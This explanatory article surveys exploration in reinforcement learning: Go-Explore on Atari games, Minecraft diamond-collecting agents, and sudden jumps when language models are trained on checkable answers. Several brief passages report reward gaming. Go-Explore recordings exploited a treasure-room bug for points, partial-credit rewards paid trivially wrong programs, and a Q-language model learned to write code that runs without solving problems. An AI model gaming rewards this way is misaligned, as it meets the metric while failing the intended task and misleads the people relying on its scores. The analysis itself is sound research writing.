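The simplest way to define cells is to shrink the screen image. The 2019 version reduced it to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness, and treated all screens with the same reduced image as one cell. Ecoffet and colleagues chose those settings by trying many combinations. In the 2021 version, the program adjusted them automatically as it explored. The program treats importantly different places as the same if cells are too coarse, and fills the archive with trivial variations if they are too fine.

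The exploration phase produces a list of button presses that works only if the game unfolds exactly as it did before. A second phase, *robustification*, uses Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm to turn such lists into a policy that can cope with randomness. The network starts near the end of the recorded sequence, close to a reward. PPO trains it until it scores at least as well as the recording, then the starting point moves slightly earlier, and this repeats until it reaches the beginning of the game. At each stage the network has already learned most of what remains, so its initial success rate is fairly high and training avoids the long stretch without progress.

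In the 2019 experiments without game-specific features, only 40% of attempts to learn from a single recording succeeded, while all five attempts with ten recordings did. Robustification took about 4.4 billion frames, compared with 1.2 billion for exploration.

### The archive calculation

The two-button lock shows how many attempts an archive can save. If the lock now lights a lamp after each correct press and resets after a wrong one, random pressing still takes 2ᴺ attempts on average.

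The archive keeps one cell for each number of lit lamps. The agent loads the state with the most lit lamps and presses a button at random. It has a one-in-two chance of lighting the next lamp, so each lamp takes two tries on average and a lock of N presses takes about 2N tries. A 20-press lock therefore takes about 40 tries instead of about a million, and a 40-press lock takes about 80 instead of about a trillion.

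Derailment reduces the saving. If the agent has to return to the frontier by pressing the buttons itself, and presses the wrong one 10% of the time, the 40-press lock takes about 1,200 tries, which is still a tiny fraction of a trillion. Losing the lamps would matter far more, because the search would become exponential again.

Go-Explore's success depends on how it defines a cell, a group of similar game states that it treats as one. In 2019, Go-Explore used shrunken screen images to define cells and found 22 rooms of Pitfall but no treasure. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to the game's many near-identical rooms, which the program could not tell apart.

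### Scores on the games and the robot arm

The 2021 *Nature* paper tested three versions of Go-Explore on the two games. One defined cells by shrunken screen images, and another by game-specific features such as the explorer's position and room number. The third, *policy-based Go-Explore*, also used such features but trained a network to travel back to cells instead of loading saved states.

| Agent or player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Game-specific features | Loads saved states to explore |
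|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best agent | 11,618 | 0 | No | No |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 | No | Yes |
| Go-Explore, game features | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | Yes | Yes |
| Policy-based Go-Explore | 97,728 | 20,093 | Yes | No |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 | – | – |
| Human record | about 1.2 million | 114,000 | – | – |

The agents' scores are averages from tests with *sticky actions*, in which the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. On Montezuma's Revenge, a cap of 400,000 frames per game, a little under two hours of play, was the main limit on the version with game features. Without the cap, one agent frequently passed 40 million points.

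The robot arm provides a more controlled comparison. Plain PPO never found a reward, and PPO with a count-based bonus and the same features that Go-Explore used to define its cells found none in two billion frames. Go-Explore found successful placements for all four shelves within 20 million frames, and 198 of 200 robustification runs then produced a reliable policy. Better features therefore can't explain the difference, but Go-Explore could also load saved states, while PPO could not.

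### Objections to the result

The announcement in November 2018 started a dispute about whether Go-Explore had solved the same problem as rival methods. Lehman and colleagues responded in December by adding two notes.

One complaint was that Go-Explore could reload any earlier moment of the game, while most other agents had to play from the start. A robot in a real building can't reload an earlier moment. The reply was that reinforcement learning usually takes place in simulators, which can save and restore their state. In a predictable game, the program can also return to an earlier moment without reloading, by replaying the recorded actions.

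Ecoffet and colleagues calculated in 2019 that, with replaying instead of reloading, the version with game features would have needed about 1.5 billion frames to finish the first level, up from 58 million. Finishing all three levels would have taken 12 billion, up from 173 million. Even 12 billion is well below the 22 billion an ordinary method had used to score about 2,500. Similarly, for the lock with 20 presses, replaying from the start raises the total from 40 presses to 420, still far from a million attempts. Reloading made the search much shorter, but most of the improvement over random exploration came from returning to the frontier, by either method.

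Critics also objected that Go-Explore explored a fully predictable version of the game, while most rivals faced randomness throughout training. Lehman and colleagues answered that often only the finished policy needs to handle randomness. A rescue robot that works reliably, for example, is useful however its developers set up the simulator. They accepted that some problems require learning under randomness, and proposed separate benchmarks for methods that face it during training and methods that face it only in testing. They also conceded that random network distillation still held the record when training included randomness.

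The size of the jump also depended heavily on the type of randomness in the tests. The first published scores, 35,410 without game features and 469,209 with them, came from tests in which the only randomness was a short delay of random length at the start. The same networks averaged 19,540 and 72,543 under sticky actions, which they had not been trained on. After further work that used sticky actions during robustification, the averages rose to 33,836 and 281,264. All of these scores beat the previous record.

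A predictable simulator can also lead the search to a useless solution. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway. If the traffic is identical every time, some lucky sequence of steps will dodge every car. The archive keeps this route and discards the one over a nearby bridge because the bridge route is longer. But no policy can learn to follow the highway route safely in real traffic. They report that this problem was not a major obstacle in their experiments but could be in other settings.

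Another concern is that the hand-made features gave the program knowledge of the game. These features were the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys held. The researchers wrote short programs to read them from the screen. One located the explorer by searching for pixels of a particular shade of red. The selection rule also favoured cells in which the explorer held more keys, so the program did not have to discover that keys were useful. The final network saw only the screen, but it learned from recordings that this knowledge had helped to produce. The features raised the average score about fortyfold, though the version without them still scored almost four times as much as the previous best agent.

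Policy-based Go-Explore was the most substantial reply. Its network receives the current screen and a goal cell. To return to a distant cell, it follows the archived route one cell at a time, receiving a reward of 1 for each intermediate cell and 3 for the last. It acts more randomly only when it has gone too long without progress. Sticky actions were on throughout training, which took 12 billion frames on Montezuma's Revenge and 10 billion on Pitfall. Early in training, the policy explored no better than random button presses, but by the end it had discovered about four times as many new cells.

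This version answers the objections about reloading and predictability, but Ecoffet and colleagues tested it only with hand-made features. The version without such features relied on reloading. Each objection therefore has a good reply, but no single version answered all of them, and the table doesn't show how well an agent would have done without both hand-made features and reloading.

### What jumped

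The version with game features scored about 150 times the previous best average in the 2021 comparison, which was 11,618. A jump caused by a discovery could look like this on a plot of published scores, but the individual runs show no sign of such a jump in the search itself.

In the 2019 experiments without game features, the number of cells in the archive was still rising linearly when the runs stopped at 1.2 billion frames. With game features, all 50 runs finished the first seven levels, after an average of 58, 104, 173, 242, 305, 373 and 432 million frames, or roughly one level every 60 million frames.

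Averages can hide jumps, so the variation between runs also matters. Finishing the first level took a mean of 58 million frames, and the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 17 million. If finishing had depended on one lucky event, the standard deviation would have been about as large as the mean. Similarly, the 20-press lock takes an average of 40 tries with an archive, with a standard deviation of about 6, whereas both figures are about a million without one.

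So the leap came from people changing the algorithm, not from an agent's luck. The exploring program pressed buttons at random, which is cruder than what DQN did, but it started from different places in the game. Chance played a larger part in the runs without game features, where only 57 of 100 finished the first level and one finished the second. But even those runs each accumulated many small discoveries.

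Scores exaggerated the improvement because the levels repeat after the third, so an agent that has mastered three can keep collecting points until time runs out. In 2019, networks trained on recordings that ended at level three finished about 50 levels on average. Measured in distinct levels, the record went from occasionally finishing one to reliably finishing three, a large advance but much less than 150-fold.

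A bug could have inflated the scores further. A particular sequence of moves lets the explorer stay in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. The highest-scoring recording exploited this bug in 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these recordings before training the networks.

### Later agents and language models

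General-purpose agents have not matched these scores. DeepMind's Agent57, published around the same time as the *Nature* work, beat the average human on all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark without loading saved states. It scored 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge and 18,756 on Pitfall after 100 billion frames, in tests without sticky actions. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues used to collect diamonds in Minecraft, scored 1,852 on Montezuma's Revenge with far less experience than Agent57. Because these agents use one method across many tasks, they are a better guide than Go-Explore to how reinforcement learning performs without special arrangements for a hard game.

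Researchers are still improving novelty bonuses. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards learning progress, which is the reduction in prediction error, rather than the error itself. A screen of static earns no reward because the predictions never improve. The agent made progress on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that training a policy to pursue novelty is inherently inefficient because the bonus changes as the agent explores. It instead explores with a tree search guided by uncertainty and, like Go-Explore, trains the policy separately.

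An agent could also start with more knowledge. People who have never played Montezuma's Revenge can guess that a key opens a door and a skull is dangerous. A language model can make the same guesses from its training text, which could raise the starting success rate, but doesn't guarantee good play. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested models that process both images and text on hard-exploration Atari games, without training them on the games. It reports a persistent "knowing-doing gap", in which the models had trouble controlling movement, relating words to what was on the screen and reasoning about context.

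A language model can also advise a reinforcement learning agent instead of playing. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) added a model's hints to what an agent observed in small grid worlds. About 76% of the hints reflected a correct reading of the grid, and the agent could learn to ignore bad ones. On a task that required long sequences of actions, the unaided agent never reached a 25% success rate during training, while the agent with hints finished at 29.5%, which is still low. On an easy task, agents succeeded nearly every time with or without hints. We would expect these results if hints mainly help agents find rare successes.

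The evidence on Montezuma's Revenge itself is weaker. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined a language model with a planner and a set of learned skills, but tested them only in the first room, where the maximum score was 400. The planner also relied on five hand-specified facts: whether the explorer was at each of four locations, and whether it had the key.

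## How did agents learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft?

Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every game, so Go-Explore could keep a list of places and return to them. Minecraft, a video game about digging, building and crafting, generates a new world for every episode. A route to a diamond in one world won't work in the next, so an agent has to learn skills that work in any world.

Diamonds lie deep underground, and mining one requires an iron pickaxe. A player who starts with nothing has to obtain twelve items, roughly in this order:

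1. Hit a tree to get a log, cut the log into planks and make sticks.
2. Build a crafting table and use it to make a wooden pickaxe.
3. Mine cobblestone with the wooden pickaxe and make a stone pickaxe.
4. Mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe, build a furnace out of cobblestone and smelt the ore into iron ingots.
5. Make an iron pickaxe, then search underground for a diamond.

These steps take very different amounts of time. According to *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, skilled players took a median of 50 seconds to make a crafting table and 2.3 minutes to make stone tools. After making an iron pickaxe, they often needed more than 10,000 further actions to find a diamond, or over eight minutes at 20 actions a second. The whole task takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

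Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) made collecting a diamond the goal of a public contest in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*. They wanted methods that learn from human play instead of huge amounts of practice, so they released over 60 million recorded pairs of game states and human actions. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021), the proposal for the next contest, reports that the first attracted more than 1,000 registrations and 662 full submissions. But no team obtained a diamond, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The organisers set the same task again in 2020, with a limit on how much each agent could practise. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) describe a third diamond contest in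 *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*. By 2022, the best earlier agents that the VPT researchers could find collected diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes, using simplified controls.

### Rewards for intermediate items

VPT and DreamerV3, the two systems best known for collecting diamonds in Minecraft, both received rewards for intermediate items, so neither had to learn from a single rare reward for the diamond.

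In each episode, DreamerV3 earned one point the first time it obtained each of the twelve items, and it gained or lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it regained or lost. VPT's designers worked backwards from a diamond pickaxe to list the items a person would gather along the way, and gave later items more weight in the reward. A full set of eight logs was worth 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4, each diamond 8/3 and a diamond pickaxe 8. An agent could earn 24 points before it found a diamond.

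These intermediate rewards matter a great deal because reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount later rewards. DreamerV3 multiplies a reward by 0.997 for each step of delay. A reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds of play, counts for about 5% of its value, and a diamond 24,000 steps away counts for less than a trillionth of a trillionth. If the diamond had been the only reward, it would have added practically nothing to the value of early steps such as walking up to a tree.

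The task's rewards are still sparse in places, especially between the iron pickaxe and the diamond. They can also be deceptive, because learning to collect one reward as fast as possible can make the next harder to reach. The quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but this leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs it to make the stone pickaxe.

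### How VPT learned from videos

VPT plays with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does. It chooses an action 20 times a second and makes tools by dragging items around a menu. With these controls, it is almost impossible to get even the first item, a log, by chance. An agent that is already facing a tree has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive actions to cut one log. If it presses or releases the button at random, it succeeds with probability 1/2⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion. At 20 actions a second, it would take over three billion years on average to press the button 60 times in a row.

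A modest prior toward holding down the attack button makes cutting a log much more likely. A policy that holds the button with 95% probability at each of the 60 steps needed succeeds on about one try in 22, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. Human players routinely hold the button down, so a policy that imitates them can begin reinforcement learning with enough successes to learn from.

The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos to imitate, but they don't show which keys the player pressed. OpenAI's researchers therefore paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers the player's action at each moment of a video. Its input includes what happened after the action as well as before it, which makes the problem much easier than deciding what to do. For example,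 if the view swings to the left, the player moved the mouse to the left. On recordings not used in training, the model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.

The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of online video, filtered it down to about 70,000 hours of ordinary play and used the model to label every frame with an action. A second network, the *foundation model*, learned to imitate the labelled players. Training adjusted it to minimise

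−Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ),

where aₜ is the player's inferred action at step t, o₁ to oₜ are the frames up to that point, and π is the probability that the network gives to the action. This is ordinary supervised learning, so the agent didn't have to explore. It took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

The foundation model could chop trees and sometimes make crafting tables, but only 0.19 per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. A second round of imitation, on videos of people starting new worlds, produced the *early-game model*. It made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks as the foundation model, but showed no new behaviours.

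In later tests, these models could complete little of the chain. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* evaluated the early-game model in 1,000 hour-long episodes. The model obtained a log in 84% of them and a crafting table in 4.7%, but never a wooden pickaxe, so agents still had to learn most of the chain through reinforcement learning.

### Which parts of VPT's training mattered

In the last stage, the VPT researchers trained a smaller version of the network with reinforcement learning for about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes. They compared four training runs to find out which parts of the method mattered.

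| Policy at the start of reinforcement learning | Penalty for departing from that policy | Average reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Almost zero | Occasional sticks; never reliably collected logs |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but failed to smelt iron |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
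| Early-game model | None | Stalled after 100,000 episodes | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |

The random policy never got past the first step, as expected from the calculation for the log. It found a few sticks by breaking leaves, which doesn't require a log.

The foundation model's failure is more informative because the agent had ore and a furnace, which put it one step away from the next reward. The researchers suggest that the imitation policy was too unlikely to use the furnace correctly, even with everything it needed, so training plateaued for lack of a first success at that step. The early-game model got past this point after extra training to imitate the opening minutes of play.

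That advantage took a long time to appear. In a preliminary comparison with slightly different settings, the researchers tried a model that had imitated people building houses. It could already make stone tools, and its reward rose faster at first. The early-game model, which had by then begun to show signs of smelting iron, overtook it only after 800,000 episodes.

The run without a penalty shows that a policy can lose its prior before the prior becomes useful. Knowing how to smelt iron earns nothing until the agent has iron ore. In the meantime, training changes the network to make it better at chopping trees, and these changes can erase the little it knows about furnaces. VPT's designers counteracted this with a penalty of

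ρ · KL(π₀, π),

where π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning, π is the current policy and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% at each of about 4,000 iterations, to about 0.03 by the end. Early in training, the agent therefore stayed close to human behaviour wherever it had no reason to do otherwise. Later it could depart from that behaviour to earn more reward. Without the penalty, the agent learned to collect only the four items that its starting policy could already obtain.

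This penalty also replaced the usual way to encourage exploration, which is to reward a policy for keeping its actions as random as possible. In Minecraft, random key presses rarely lead anywhere new, while imitating a person often does.

A weakness of these comparisons is that each result comes from a single training run, because of the cost. The VPT researchers argue that this matters less because deep learning results tend to vary little between runs. That argument is hard to rely on here, because the time to a rare first success typically varies by about as much as its average. The random policy had so little chance of success that its run doesn't need repeating, but the foundation model might have learned to smelt iron with another seed or more time.

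### How VPT compared with people

The paid players also tried to make a diamond pickaxe. They made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found a diamond in 15%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. VPT did slightly better than the players up to the first diamond, making iron pickaxes in over 80% of its episodes and finding diamonds in almost 20%. But it made a diamond pickaxe only about a fifth as often as they did.

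The ratios between these figures show that VPT fell behind people after finding a diamond. Once they had an iron pickaxe, both VPT and people found a diamond about a quarter of the time. But people who found a diamond went on to make a diamond pickaxe in four cases out of five, compared with about one in eight for VPT. Making the pickaxe takes three diamonds, two sticks and another visit to a crafting table. "Human-level" is therefore a fair description of VPT's diamond mining, but not of its ability to make a diamond pickaxe.

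### How DreamerV3 learned without human data

DreamerV3 started from a random policy and had no recordings of human play to imitate. Hafner and colleagues built it from three networks that train at the same time.

The *world model* learns to compress each image into a short code and to predict the next code from the current one and the agent's action. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The *actor* is the policy. It learns almost entirely from imagined play, which starts from a moment in the agent's stored experience and continues inside the world model. Training makes an action more probable if it led to a better result than the critic estimated.

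Each imagined sequence lasts only about 15 steps, or less than a second of play, which is too short for planning to build a furnace. The critic compensates by estimating the reward that comes after the sequence ends. If it has learned that holding iron ore usually leads to reward, the actor gets credit for reaching the ore, even when the furnace comes much later. Repeated updates pass this credit back to earlier and earlier situations.

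The world model is probably the main reason DreamerV3 needed no human data. It learns from every frame, including the many without reward, because it always has a next image to predict. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by switching off one source of learning at a time, and found that performance depended mostly on predicting images and much less on predicting rewards. DreamerV3 also trains on each stored step about 32 times on average.

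Imagined play lets the actor practise many times from the moments around a rare success, so it can learn more from each one. But the agent must first collect some diamonds in the actual game, because until then the world model has no examples from which to learn that diamonds bring a reward.

DreamerV3 gives the actor a small bonus for varying its actions, to keep it exploring. Many algorithms rescale rewards to a standard size, which can magnify noise when real rewards are rare. DreamerV3 scales large rewards down but leaves small ones unchanged, so the bonus keeps its influence until the agent has found behavior worth repeating.

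### An easier version of the game

DreamerV3 faced a different exploration problem from VPT. Hafner and colleagues adopted a block-breaking rule from earlier work because a random policy has trouble keeping a key pressed. This removed the obstacle behind the 1/2⁶⁰ figure. DreamerV3 could also make a pickaxe by choosing an abstract crafting action instead of dragging items around a menu. It received a small image, a list of everything in its inventory, and the largest amount of each item it had held so far, so it could tell which rewards it had already collected.

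Hafner and colleagues also fixed faults in the original contest environment, which ended the episode as soon as the agent broke a block of diamond ore. The diamond sometimes fell to the ground instead of going straight into the inventory, so many successful episodes ended before the agent could pick it up and earn the reward.

These changes make it misleading to compare DreamerV3 directly with VPT. It is better to compare it with the three standard algorithms that Hafner and colleagues also ran on the diamond task. None of the three found a diamond, although some got as far as the iron pickaxe.

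### One diamond or reliable diamonds

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 with ten seeds. In all ten runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. By the end of training, however, the agents found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. An episode could last 30 minutes, while an experienced person finds a diamond in about 20 minutes. Scientific American (2025) reported Hafner's estimate that the agent needed about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond. A full training run also took nine days, with 64 copies of the game running in parallel.

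An agent can find a diamond in 100% of runs but only 0.4% of episodes because each run contains so many episodes. An episode lasts at most 36,000 steps, so a run of 100 million steps contains at least about 2,800 episodes. Even an agent that succeeded in only 0.1% of episodes would very probably find a diamond in that many.

The average score gives a third picture. DreamerV3 scored 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the algorithm IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. Each item is worth one point, so apart from the small health rewards, the average score is the sum of the success rates for the twelve items:

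average score ≈ p(log) + p(planks) + … + p(iron pickaxe) + p(diamond).

The last term, 0.004, is the contribution from collecting diamonds, the achievement that made headlines. Without it, DreamerV3's average score would still round to 9.1, so its two-point lead over IMPALA came from collecting the earlier items more reliably.

Whether a learning curve shows a jump also depends on what is measured. DreamerV3's success rates, meaning the share of episodes in which the agent obtained each item, were still improving when training ended, and the rate for diamonds had reached only 0.4%. On an axis from 0% to 100%, the diamond curve would look almost flat. But whether a run has ever found a diamond changes from no to yes in a single episode, however slowly its success rate is changing. The share of the ten runs that had found a diamond went from 0% to 100%.

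DreamerV3's diamond collection doesn't meet the definition of a discovery-driven jump, because its first successes weren't followed by a fast rise in the success rate within the 100 million steps. One reason the rate didn't rise quickly is that the agent had few successes to learn from. Even if it had succeeded at its final rate throughout training, it would have found diamonds in only about eleven of 2,800 full-length episodes.

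Another reason is that an agent can't simply repeat a success in Minecraft. Unlike the two-button lock, where the same ten presses work every time, each new Minecraft world has its diamonds in different places. The agent therefore has to learn how to search, and one lucky find teaches it little about that. VPT had a human prior and well over 100 times as much practice as DreamerV3 before it reached a rate of almost 20%.

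### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes the next agent in the series, Dreamer 4, which learned from about 2,500 hours of the recordings OpenAI had paid for, without ever practising in the game. Dreamer 4 first learned a world model from the recordings, then imitated the players, and finally improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. It used mouse and keyboard controls, without DreamerV3's abstract crafting actions.

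Tests in 1,000 hour-long episodes show what the final stage added:

| Item | Episodes with the item after imitation only | After reinforcement learning in imagined play |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The gains are larger at later steps in the chain, which could happen without any sudden discovery because small improvements at each step multiply. The diamond result is based on seven successful episodes out of 1,000, so the true rate could easily be half or twice the measured rate.

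Dreamer 4 also had help with planning. During the tests, it received a fixed sequence of instructions, from mining logs to mining diamonds. The imitation policy obtained an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with these instructions, while a version trained without task instructions did so in 0.1%. Dreamer 4 didn't have to discover diamonds either, because the recordings marked when people mined them. Its result is evidence about learning from recordings and provides little evidence about exploration.

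The same paper reports that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI's researchers found online, but they trained VPT on only the 70,000 hours left after filtering. Compared with those 70,000 hours, the reduction is still about 28-fold. The comparison also uses VPT as it was before reinforcement learning, when it couldn't collect diamonds.

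| Agent | Controls | Human play used | Practice in the game | Length of test episode | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Mouse and keyboard | 70,000 hours of video, plus about 2,000 hours with recorded actions | Roughly 200,000 hours | 10 minutes | Almost 20% |
| DreamerV3 | Simplified | None | 1,400 hours | Up to 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | Mouse and keyboard | 2,500 hours with recorded actions | None | 60 minutes | 0.7% |

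Once it had an iron pickaxe, Dreamer 4 collected a diamond only about 2% of the time, even with an hour to search, while VPT did so about a quarter of the time in ten-minute episodes. VPT's practice in the real game may explain part of this difference. The VPT paper reports that the agent learned efficient mining patterns and explored caves, and it was rewarded for collecting more diamonds after the first.

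### Results from 2026

Researchers still use the diamond task, often to test systems that separate deciding what to do from doing it. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026) paired a language model that issues written instructions with a controller based on DreamerV3. Across seven environments, including the MineRL diamond task, the pair generally outperformed both the controller alone and a language model that chose each low-level action.

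*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a way to explore without rewards. Its system, Mirror, uses a video model trained on videos of people playing Minecraft. Given the current view, the model generates a short video of what should happen next. A second network, which starts out random, predicts the actions that would produce that video. The agent tries those actions and learns from the result, since even a failed attempt shows what the actions do.

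Random variation in its actions gets Mirror past steps that it can't yet perform. At the first tree, for example, the video model keeps outputting a broken tree as the target, so the agent keeps trying until a random variation produces the right action. The agent learns from that success and can go on to the next step, so it needs luck for only one step at a time rather than for the whole sequence. Go-Explore gets a similar benefit by using its archive to return to the furthest point reached, although Mirror has to play its way there in every new world.

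Mirror obtained an iron pickaxe in this way, without rewards or recorded human actions. Human play still contributed a great deal, because the video model had learned from almost 3,000 hours of it. In a separate experiment, Ryu and colleagues trained the system on recorded actions, without practice in the game. It obtained diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4, or in roughly 5% of episodes if the baseline is the 0.7% above.

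Language-model agents have since gone from collecting diamonds to beating the game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four general-purpose coding agents from Google DeepMind into a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after a little more than 27 hours. They died 605 times and wrote 2,783 programs. The run cost about $520 at list prices.

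These agents had easier controls than VPT. They read the game's state as text and acted by writing programs for Mineflayer, a software library with ready-made commands for digging, crafting and attacking, and an add-on that finds walking routes. Faldor and colleagues report only one run, on the Easy difficulty setting, so their result doesn't provide a success rate.

An agent that knows the recipes still has to find the diamonds. *EviCraft* (2026) tests whether Minecraft agents can find things they can't see. A language-model agent completed the diamond-pickaxe stage in 28 of 30 attempts under an easier condition and 9 of 30 under a harder one. In one example from the easier condition, the agent mined three nearby ore sites after travelling about 35 blocks. In an example from the harder condition, it travelled about 466 blocks and ran out of time without finding a diamond.

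On a curve of record results, the Gemini run is a leap from occasionally collecting a diamond to finishing the entire game. No Minecraft training run shows a corresponding jump, because Faldor and colleagues used agents that weren't built for the game. The agents already knew about Minecraft from general training, and made the rest of their progress by writing programs, reading the errors and keeping notes.

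## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning show the same jumps?

A language model starts reinforcement learning with a much stronger prior than most game-playing agents. It has learned from vast amounts of text, including worked solutions in mathematics and programming, so it already solves many problems some of the time and can improve on them gradually from the first step. In the trillion-parameter run by Tang and colleagues, for example, average reward rose steadily over the first 2,800 steps. The clearest jumps have come on problems the model almost never solved at the start.

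### Training on checkable answers

Developers do much of this training on problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model reads a problem, writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer. A checker then compares the answer with the known solution or, for programming problems, runs the model's code against tests, and the reward is usually all-or-nothing.

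When only fully correct solutions are rewarded, a solution thousands of words long with one slip in the last line earns the same as nonsense. If the model rarely gets everything right, the reward is sparse, and with GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Partial credit is easy to give in programming, but grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument takes a lot of work.

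### The DELTA experiment

Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a collection of synthetic programming problems, to test whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to solve problems it had no realistic chance of solving beforehand. Some of the problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots, each carrying a tape of coloured symbols. The player's program can remove a symbol from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and send the robot to be accepted or rejected. Sun and colleagues invented a written notation for these programs, so models could not have seen it in their training text.

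In the main experiment, the program had to accept a tape if it contained a given sequence anywhere, such as BRRR (one blue symbol and three red). The experiment used 742 of these puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has four billion parameters. Before training, it solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

In one failed answer, the model sensibly planned a machine that tracks how much of BRRR it has read, but its program rejected the tape at the first symbol that didn't fit. At best, it would have accepted only tapes that begin with BRRR. The program also left out keywords that the notation requires. After training, the model wrote a program that returned to an earlier stage when a partial match failed and continued searching.

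Sun and colleagues tried three ways of training the model. With plain GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward, it made no progress. With partial credit for each test passed, its score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. This may be because partial credit also rewards bad programs. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct.

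The third method started with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. This was the run that stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before jumping to nearly 100%. A thousand steps took about three days on 16 graphics processors, so the flat stretch lasted a little over a day.

The model probably had some successes during that stretch. Each step used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles, so a success rate of 0.01% would produce one success every 13 steps, and a rate of 0.5% almost four per step. Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. It could also have come from slow amplification of earlier successes, but it counts as a discovery-driven jump in either case.

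### How much help the model had

The model had human help in finding the solution. People designed the warm-up, wrote the tests that made partial credit possible, saw that the all-or-nothing reward failed on its own, and decided when to switch rewards.

A second way to reach the same result also depended on human choices. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on simpler Manufactoria puzzles, then on an intermediate type, and finally on the target puzzles. When the intermediate puzzles involved matching patterns on the tape, the model mastered the target puzzles almost completely. When they involved reading the tape as a binary number, its success rate on the target puzzles stayed low. The two intermediate types were about equally hard, so the skill they involved mattered as well as their difficulty.

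The warm-up doesn't always work. In a harder type of puzzle, the program had to put a sequence at the front of the tape but could add symbols only at the end. Partial credit rose a little and levelled off, while the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero.

Two other interventions made the jump come earlier. One put up to three of the model's recent successes back into the group when the same puzzle came up again. The other also showed the model which tests it had failed and let it continue its answer. The first result fits the idea that a shortage of successes was causing the delay. However, replaying successes slowed convergence, and feedback made training less stable.

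Other experiments confirm that the choice of reward can determine whether a model learns at all. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model initially produced a target output about 0.5% of the time. Training with a sparse reward failed, while a reward for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. On a reasoning task, the model stayed at around 10% with the sparse reward but passed 90% when it earned increasing rewards for each correct step. A starting success rate above zero therefore does not guarantee a jump within a training run.

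A model trained with partial credit can also learn the wrong part of a task. In Agashe and colleagues' experiment on the programming language Q, the reward included credit for each test passed. With ordinary GRPO, the model mostly learned to write code that runs. The share of valid Q programs rose from 3% to 89%, but only 5% of the programs solved their problem.

### Other runs and transfer to new problems

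Sun and colleagues saw the same plateau and jump in three more runs. One used the same model on the pattern-matching puzzles, and another used Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on the original puzzles. In the third, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write programs that predict where objects will be after bouncing inside a container.

The bouncing task is the best evidence that a jump can happen without a warm-up. The model could already solve a few of the easiest problems, so Sun and colleagues used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Its success rate stayed near zero until around step 200, then jumped to about 70%. The researchers had still made the task easier by training only on the simplest level of each of six problem types.

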